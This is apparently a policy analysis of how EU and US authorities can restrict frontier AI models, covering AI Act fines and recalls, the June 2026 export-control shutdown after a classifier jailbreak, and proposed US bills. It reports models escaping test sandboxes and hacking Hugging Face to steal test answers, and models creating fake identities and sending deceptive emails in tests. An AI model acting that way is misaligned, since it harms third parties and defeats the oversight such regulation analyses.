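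The official text, including amendments up to July 2026, sets no lower maximum fine for failing to supply information or access, though some accounts give one. Christoph, for example, puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. A lower maximum would have been a weakness, because a developer could have hidden a damaging test result and risked only the smaller fine.

A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet, according to Christoph. That is plenty to make a company hand over documents, but it may not be enough to make one give up its main product. Suppose a developer earns 10% of its worldwide turnover from selling one model in the EU. The maximum fine then equals 3.6 months of those sales. If the Commission asks the developer to withdraw the model for a year and it obeys, it would lose sales worth more than three times the fine, though it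 would save something on computing, so it might prefer to pay the fine.

The Commission could respond with a new request and a new fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow until the developer complied. But it doesn't specify their rate or when the Commission may impose them, so a developer would probably contest them. Customers may put more pressure on the developer than either kind of penalty. A bank is unlikely to build its systems on a model that the Commission has publicly asked the developer to withdraw.

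Fines also take time, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Access as broad as an employee's

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

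Article 92 of the Act mentions only source code and "appropriate technical means" of access. Article 2 of the Regulation adds the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Officials can ask for all the access the developer gives its own employees, and the list is not exhaustive. They can specify how fast the model must respond, so a developer can't hinder an evaluation with a slow connection. They can also make the developer switch off any logs that would reveal what they are testing, which makes it harder to train the model to pass.

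With that access, officials could run the missing week-long tests themselves if they had enough computing power and people who know what to look for.

When the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is more specific than the White House accord, which doesn't define independence. But the Commission only has to consider these links, so it can still hire experts who have them. A strict ban might exclude many of the people who can test a frontier model.

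The Regulation also limits replies to preliminary findings to 50 pages, to keep developers from overwhelming officials with documents. A developer may attach evidence of a proportionate length, and has at least 21 days to reply.

### Keeping a model off the market during an investigation

Article 5(3) of the Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission needs a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the developer appears on first examination to have broken the Act. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

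The order can prevent a developer from making a model available on the EU market. The AI Act defines a model's first supply as one form of making it available, so the Commission could arguably use this power to stop a launch. This is the closest the Act comes to a veto on a general-purpose model before release. The Commission would still have to identify a breach that had already happened, such as a developer's failure to notify it once the developer knew it was developing one of the most advanced models. The Regulation sets no limit on how long an order can last.

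A court might strike down the power. The Regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act as its legal basis. These require the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but neither mentions interim measures. A developer could argue that only legislators can give the Commission the power to close a market, as they did in competition law and the Digital Services Act. The Commission could answer that urgent orders are a normal part of such proceedings. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine.

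Even so, the threat is serious for a developer, because going to an EU court does not normally suspend the Commission's decision. Unless a judge granted urgent relief, the model would stay off the market during the case and the developer would lose sales, as it would while a review clock was stopped. The threat of such an order alone led TikTok to suspend its rewards programme.

### What happens if a developer breaks a commitment

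Under Article 6(2) of the Regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if a developer breaks a binding commitment. It can also do so if the developer gave it misleading information, if the agreed measures don't work or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

Reopening a case is a weaker remedy than the one in competition law, where the Commission could fine Microsoft for breaking its commitment without proving the original offence. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for ignoring "a measure requested under Article 93", but the developer offers a commitment, so it may not count as a requested measure. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment does count, but if the court disagreed, the Commission would have to prove the original breach. It would be safest for the Commission to put the most important commitments into a formal request as well.

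The developer can't easily avoid a fine by waiting. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose one, and each request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years. Court proceedings can extend the ten-year limit.

### What it means to withdraw or recall a model

Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request the withdrawal or recall of "the model", but the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for an "AI system". A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained component inside it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that amendments in July 2026 left both definitions, which are in Article 3, unchanged.

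A court would probably apply the definitions for AI systems to general-purpose models, because otherwise the Commission's strongest powers would have no clear meaning. Those definitions follow the usual distinction between withdrawal, which stops supply, and recall, which takes a product back.

If a developer hosts its model, withdrawal might only stop it from accepting new customers, or it might cut off everybody if each answer the model gives counts as a new act of supply. A recall avoids this ambiguity because it includes disabling use. For a hosted model, that would presumably mean shutting off access in the EU. This should include copies on cloud companies' servers and versions that customers have fine-tuned, because otherwise the developer's customers could keep using the model through those.

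The borrowed definition of recall also has two gaps. First, it concerns systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a recall, read literally, would not reach a private user's copy. Second, it covers "any measure aiming to achieve" the result, so a developer that had published its weights might comply by deleting the files and asking people to destroy their copies, even if most ignored the request.

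The Commission can avoid most of these arguments by drafting its request carefully. It could list the versions and features the developer must switch off, the customers who lose access, the deadline, and the evidence that would allow the model to return. It could also choose a restriction, which fits the Act's wording better because the definition of "making available" does cover models. An eight-hour limit on unsupervised sessions, for example, would let most European businesses keep using the model.

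All three measures apply only to the EU market. The developer could continue to sell the model elsewhere and use it inside the company.

### The first inquiries

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that they did it to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic also reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

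The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. In competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request, though it can't lie. The AI Act doesn't distinguish simple requests from other requests, so a refusal could lead to a fine.

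Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that the requests covered three topics, including whether models ran in environments they could not escape. In a speech five days later, Virkkunen listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models.

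On the day of the speech, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc dates the requests to October, so they may have been a second round after the August letters. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

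Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the planned formal investigations of both companies could be delayed until January. The Commission has not publicly ordered an evaluation, requested a measure or proposed a fine in either case.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The case may depend on the exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If the models that escaped were unreleased, their developers can argue that the Act did not apply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The New York Times called this a murky area for enforcement.

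Whether the exemption applies therefore depends largely on which models were involved and when each went on sale. The Next Web described one of the two OpenAI models, Sol, as the company's flagship. If Sol was already available in the EU when it hacked Hugging Face, the exemption would be much harder to apply to it, even though OpenAI was testing it at the time. The other model might still be exempt, in which case the Commission could have power over only one of the two models involved in the break-in.

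The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another route, which is to treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A developer with advanced models on sale must assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models, including loss of control. An escape from a test may show that the developer's methods of containing such models are poor. This is a reasonable ground for asking questions but a less convincing one for a fine, because the duty concerns the models on sale and the escaped model may not be one of them.

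Article 2(8) does not exempt tests "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trials of a system's intended purpose, carried out to collect data. An accidental break-in to another company's servers doesn't fit that definition well, even though it happened in the real world.

OpenAI's lawyers could also argue that the Commission can't fine the company for conduct that took place before the Commission had the power to fine. The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack, although developers' duties had applied since August 2025.

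Both companies have answered the requests, so no court has had to decide any of this. They had good reason to cooperate, since refusing could itself lead to a fine and would have looked bad after a break-in. A fine or an order to change how they test models would give them much more reason to go to court. Legislators could remove the doubt by applying the duties as soon as a company starts using a highly capable model internally.

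### Staff and outside help

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Virkkunen had given slightly different figures a few weeks earlier in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

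A safety unit of 38 people is small for this work. If each condition needed five people, like the one on week-long sessions, the unit could handle only seven at a time and do nothing else. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

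The Office can get help from the scientific panel, though most of the panel's members also have academic jobs. The Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These channels cost little to run and could reveal a problem that a developer had left out of its answers.

The Commission can also save effort by treating developers differently. Most leading Western developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta has not, and Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. In its guidelines, the Commission warns companies that haven't signed to expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. This rewards cooperation, in line with the enforcement pyramid, and lets a small office concentrate on the developers it knows least about.

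### Will the Commission use its strongest powers?

The Commission prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers, which *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes as "a first tool of choice". It says that it may use its formal powers where these dialogues are not sufficient.

Critics think enforcement has been too slow. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

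Researchers and campaign groups had asked the Commission in July to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

American pressure makes a severe measure riskier for the EU. After the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission was willing to penalise a large American company, but it now has a better idea of how the United States might respond to the next penalty. The New York Times also reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation.

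The August requests and the planned investigations suggest that the Commission will use the lower and middle steps. Binding commitments on how OpenAI and Anthropic contain their models during tests seem the most likely result. They would let the Commission avoid a dispute over the research exemption, and the companies already have an interest in preventing further break-ins. A withdrawal is much less likely in these cases, because it would take the models away from European customers but leave both companies free to run the kind of test that went wrong.

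## How the US government restricted Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government caused Anthropic to take its two best models off the market for more than two weeks and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its next release, even though the United States has no law for licensing AI models. The European Commission has broad legal powers over AI models but has not yet used the severe ones.

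### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

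Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. Officials also asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

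At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The company disabled both models for all customers the same day.

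On 26 June, a second letter let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American companies and federal agencies, Quartz reported. Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The letter did not mention Fable 5, which remained unavailable to the public. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

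### Why Americans lost access too

The first letter restricted only one group of users, defined by nationality. It led to a full withdrawal because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't show whether a user in the United States is American.

Many people also use a model without dealing with its developer. A bank might build Fable 5 into its software, which passes on requests from staff in a dozen countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the controls could reach any internal tool or automated agent that sends requests to the model. To keep serving American users, Anthropic would have needed every business customer to separate them from its other users first. Because the order took effect immediately, the only safe way to comply was to shut the models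 off for everyone.

Commerce could have given Anthropic a few weeks to build such checks, but that would have left the models available to the foreigners it was worried about. Commerce probably focused on foreigners because of the law it was using, not because of the danger itself. An American criminal could have used the same trick to get past Fable 5's safeguards, but export controls don't cover an American using a product in the US.

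### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The fullest official explanation came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls at the Commerce Department. Members of Congress asked him whether the order had followed a call from Amazon's chief executive to the White House. Kessler replied that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said CAISI, the government's testing centre, was responsible for such assessments. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions an anonymously sourced report that officials feared a group linked to China would use the flaw to gain access to Mythos's abilities.

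Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous ones. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. It said the Amazon technique had got some requests within this margin past the classifiers without unlocking the model's dangerous abilities, and had produced only routine defensive work. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic said that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

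If Anthropic is right, the shutdown took almost nothing away from attackers. But Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and a technique that exposes minor flaws today might expose serious ones once refined. The government has not published the evidence that would settle this. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, it is hard to see why the order was urgent, but it may have reached that view only during the shutdown.

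### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the technique described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though outsiders would need to know how Anthropic chose those cases before relying on the figure. Fable 5 tells the user when it has blocked a request and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

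The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Even a low rate of false alarms affects many people, because few users are attackers. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses the forbidden technique, and the classifier wrongly stops 1% of the others (both figures are invented). Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 that use the technique and about 10,000 that don't. Within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

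According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepted three duties in exchange for Lutnick's decision. It must find and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give officials access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, quickly share significant new jailbreaks (ways of getting past safeguards), and provide staff and computing power for government tests.

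The three duties are weak conditions. None has a published deadline, measure of success or penalty, so Anthropic could hardly fail to meet them. The government could impose the licence requirement again, but nobody has said what would lead it to do so.

Anthropic has proposed a way to make such decisions more predictable. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four questions:

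- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question. A government could announce in advance which scores on the same scale would lead to a warning, a restriction or a shutdown. The government would have to do the scoring itself, or at least check it, because a developer has an incentive to give its own model's flaws low scores.

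### Whether using a model counts as an export

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce can issue them quickly. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, did not have to sign off on the letter, and they did not review it.

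Commerce had never used its powers this way. It relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners worldwide. It also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) asked whether Commerce had followed that law's interagency and public notice process before identifying the models as an emerging technology.

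A more basic problem is that Anthropic's customers send questions to the model and get answers back, but never receive the model itself. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think Commerce lacks that power now.

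The government's best reply is that enough access to a model might amount to handing over part of the technology. A rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Export rules let companies release a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

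Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave a court much less reason to decide whether the order was lawful. No judge had rejected Commerce's power to impose such controls before they ended, so Commerce still has that power, although it looks legally doubtful.

### How OpenAI came to stagger GPT-5.6

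Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first, but OpenAI received no formal order. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

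Accounts differ on how much control the government had. Stan reported that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), referred only to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Approval would let officials veto any customer, but they might have no say if OpenAI only told them who was taking part. OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend against cyberattacks.

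The limited release began on 26 June. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the model would go on general sale on 9 July, and it did, after a delay of 13 days.

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Without a public list of those changes, we can't tell whether the delay made the model safer. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted," and adding that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI still had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion after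 what had happened to Anthropic, though the official may be right about the law.

Both reviews dealt mainly with people misusing the models to attack computers. The reviewers may have paid less attention to what the models do on their own. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of OpenAI's model. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had turned off important safeguards for the tests, so the results don't show how the models behave for ordinary customers, but they suggest that a review limited to jailbreaks would miss a serious risk.

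### The 30-day review and the unpublished framework

Officials were improvising in June because the voluntary 30-day review in Trump's executive order of 2 June was not yet in place. The order gave them 60 days to write a framework for the review and to develop a secret test of hacking ability, which they would use to determine which models the review covers. Developers and officials would jointly choose the trusted partners who get a model first.

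The draft that Trump declined to sign in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that. A developer could finish the review on time and still spend months selling only to those partners.

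The order's statement that it does not create compulsory licensing applies to only one of its sections. A later section preserves the powers departments already have under other laws, so Lutnick's letter did not contradict the order.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official argued that the government doesn't have to broadcast a document just because it is unclassified. What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended briefings on it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported these details:

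- It covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- It leaves out open models and does not restrict them after release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.
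- Officials from several parts of government carry out the review, and they want models that are close to ready for release.

The limit on employees could matter a great deal because it would cover a company's use of its own model before launch, which most AI rules do not. It would also burden a company whose engineers rely on its newest model to write code. Leaving out open models is harder to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can recall them once they are released.

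Critics objected most to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation said a rulebook for protecting the public can't work if only the companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" made in secret. Smaller companies told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer models the government had approved, and some didn't know whether they could submit their own. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

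It makes sense to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could train their models to do badly on tests they had seen. There is less reason to keep the definitions, deadlines and rules for choosing trusted partners secret.

### How later models reached the market

It is harder to tell what part the government played in later releases.

| Model | General release | Who limited it | What is known about government review |
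|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June, then again from 1 July | Commerce Department, by licence requirement | Tests before launch and during the shutdown |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request | CAISI tests during the limited release |
| Mythos 5.1 | None; partners only from 1 September | Anthropic | US bodies reportedly tested it before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Within days of its limited release on 3 September | OpenAI | OpenAI's safety notices mention none |
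| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Anthropic, through safeguards on hacking and biology | Unclear |

OpenAI itself delayed GPT-6 Astra after deciding that the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company spent several weeks strengthening and testing safeguards. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first offered the model to a limited set of organisations and kept its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Neither this post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions government approval.

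A review of Anthropic's models before release is likely because the company promised early access in June. It reportedly gave Mythos 5.1 to US testing bodies but, for the first time, not to Britain's AI Security Institute (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). In November it released Fable 5.2 to everyone and let organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

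These companies may be limiting their own releases to avoid another order, which is the effect a credible threat should have. But they might have limited them anyway. Anthropic had restricted the first Mythos model to selected partners in April, two months before the government stepped in, and OpenAI's policy already called for stronger safeguards at the critical level.

### The backlash and the case for stepping in

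The restrictions divided Trump's allies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that Trump's strategy a year earlier had been to win the AI race through innovation, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported other reactions. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said this was how to "crash the U.S. AI market". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called it "hugely bearish" for investors, who may value AI companies less if the government can delay their best products. Mark Pincus, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear rules but said it was hard to build with "a moving target".

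Sacks's argument depends on what foreign rivals can do. Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems as capable as the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, holding back an American model denies attackers little and may send its customers to a Chinese competitor. But it is also a reason to give defenders the best models quickly, as the second letter did by restoring Mythos 5 to organisations that run critical infrastructure.

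Supporters of government involvement argue that it is worth waiting a few weeks to check the safeguards on a model that could help criminals or foreign spies break into computers. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, called the government's involvement "actually super important" but wanted a balance between safety and broad access. On the day it shut down its models, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It complained that the June order followed no such process.

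### What other developers could learn from June

Developers learned in June that one cabinet secretary can take a leading model off the US market in an evening, without a new law or the agreement of other departments. Before then, they could reasonably have thought that the government would never do so. In July, when a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

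But the government kept the restriction for only 18 days, about 5% of the commercial life of a model that will be obsolete in a year. It may have ended the shutdown because it had what it wanted, or because industry complaints and fear of foreign competition made the shutdown too difficult to continue. Several news outlets suggested the second explanation, though officials have not confirmed it. To get its model back, Anthropic added a classifier, accepted more false alarms and agreed to cooperate more closely. The episode is good evidence that the threat of restriction can produce changes of that size, but little evidence on whether the government could make a developer give up a profitable capability for good.

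The lack of published criteria weakens the threat further. In the model of threats described earlier, a penalty influences a developer only to the extent that not complying makes it more likely. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and still received the letter three days afterwards. A developer that can't tell which flaws will lead to a shutdown has reason to stay on good terms with officials, but less reason to fix any particular flaw.

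Anthropic also had unusual reasons to comply without contesting the restrictions. It had recently filed to go public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the share sale. A company not planning a share sale, or one facing a shutdown of several months, might go to court instead, and the legal objections give it a fair chance of winning.

Export-control powers also suit only some dangers. They suit a model that foreign spies might misuse, but would be a poor fit for one that gives Americans dangerous medical advice or breaks into other companies' servers during a week-long run for a customer. To restrict those models at home, the government would need the developer's consent or a new law, such as one of the bills now before Congress.

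## Which graded powers the US bills would create

Three proposals in Congress would let the government restrict an AI model inside the United States because it is unsafe, which export controls could not do in June. Three House members released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases on Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, which dates from July. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth text, which Anthropic circulated among congressional offices and Politico published in October, would have a court decide whether to block a model.

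Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

### What each proposal would allow

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Required | Not required, but models must meet federal standards | Not required | Not required |
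| Who tests the model | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verifiers | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Conditions and limits | Probably, as terms of approval | Safety standards, limits on capability growth, minimum human oversight | No binding federal safety standards | None that Commerce could set |
| Who can stop a model | The government | The Commerce Secretary | The government | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
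| Grounds for an emergency halt | Less important before release, when the developer needs approval anyway | "Serious and immediate danger" | In the July version, imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Mostly overridden |

### Approval before release

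A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, while a halt order puts it on the government. Suppose tests leave a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that the model is safe, the regulator can refuse to license it. If the government must show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it has to leave the model on sale. Under these hypothetical standards, who bears the burden of proof determines the outcome whenever the chance of danger is between 5% and 50%. Many frontier models could fall in that range because the tests are still crude.

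Only the MONITOR Act would require a licence. Licensing usually brings milder powers too, because an official who can refuse a model can also bargain over the terms of its release, as China's regulator does. Those terms could include further tests or a staged release. It would be better for the law to list them, so that developers would know what officials could ask for and could challenge a demand that went further.

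Schiff made a general case for legislation in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He argued that Congress had failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI publicly called for licences for powerful models in 2023.

Some opponents object to licensing on principle. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* quotes Will Duffield of the Cato Institute calling an advocacy group's earlier AI licensing bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means stopping speech before anyone has heard it, which American courts rarely allow. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that a licensing law could still survive the objection.

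The practical objection is that a licensing office can be too small for its job. In comments on a plan from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that a check before release would be effective only once CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier model. An understaffed office would have to approve models it had barely examined or make developers wait. The institute also said that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could perhaps test models faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors. This is an argument against the MONITOR Act's reliance on outside verifiers, but not against its licence.

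### Federal standards and limits on growth

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before customers or the company's own staff began to use it. The model would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would therefore cover months of internal use that a check at launch would miss. It might still miss a model that escaped during its first tests, before any internal deployment.

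Unlike the other two bills, the draft would also let CAISI require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into developing a model, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their own successors. Short of a ban, CAISI could require a person to approve each large training run, or cap the computing power a developer gives to AI agents doing research.

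A cap on computing would be easier to enforce than a cap on capabilities, because officials can count chips and hours. Measurements of capabilities depend on the test, and a developer close to the limit would have a reason to train its model to score badly. But developers learn to get more capability out of the same amount of computing, so a cap that is strict enough today might be too loose a year later.

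Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a model hacked a server, the server's owners could claim compensation even if officials had approved the model or never noticed the break-in.

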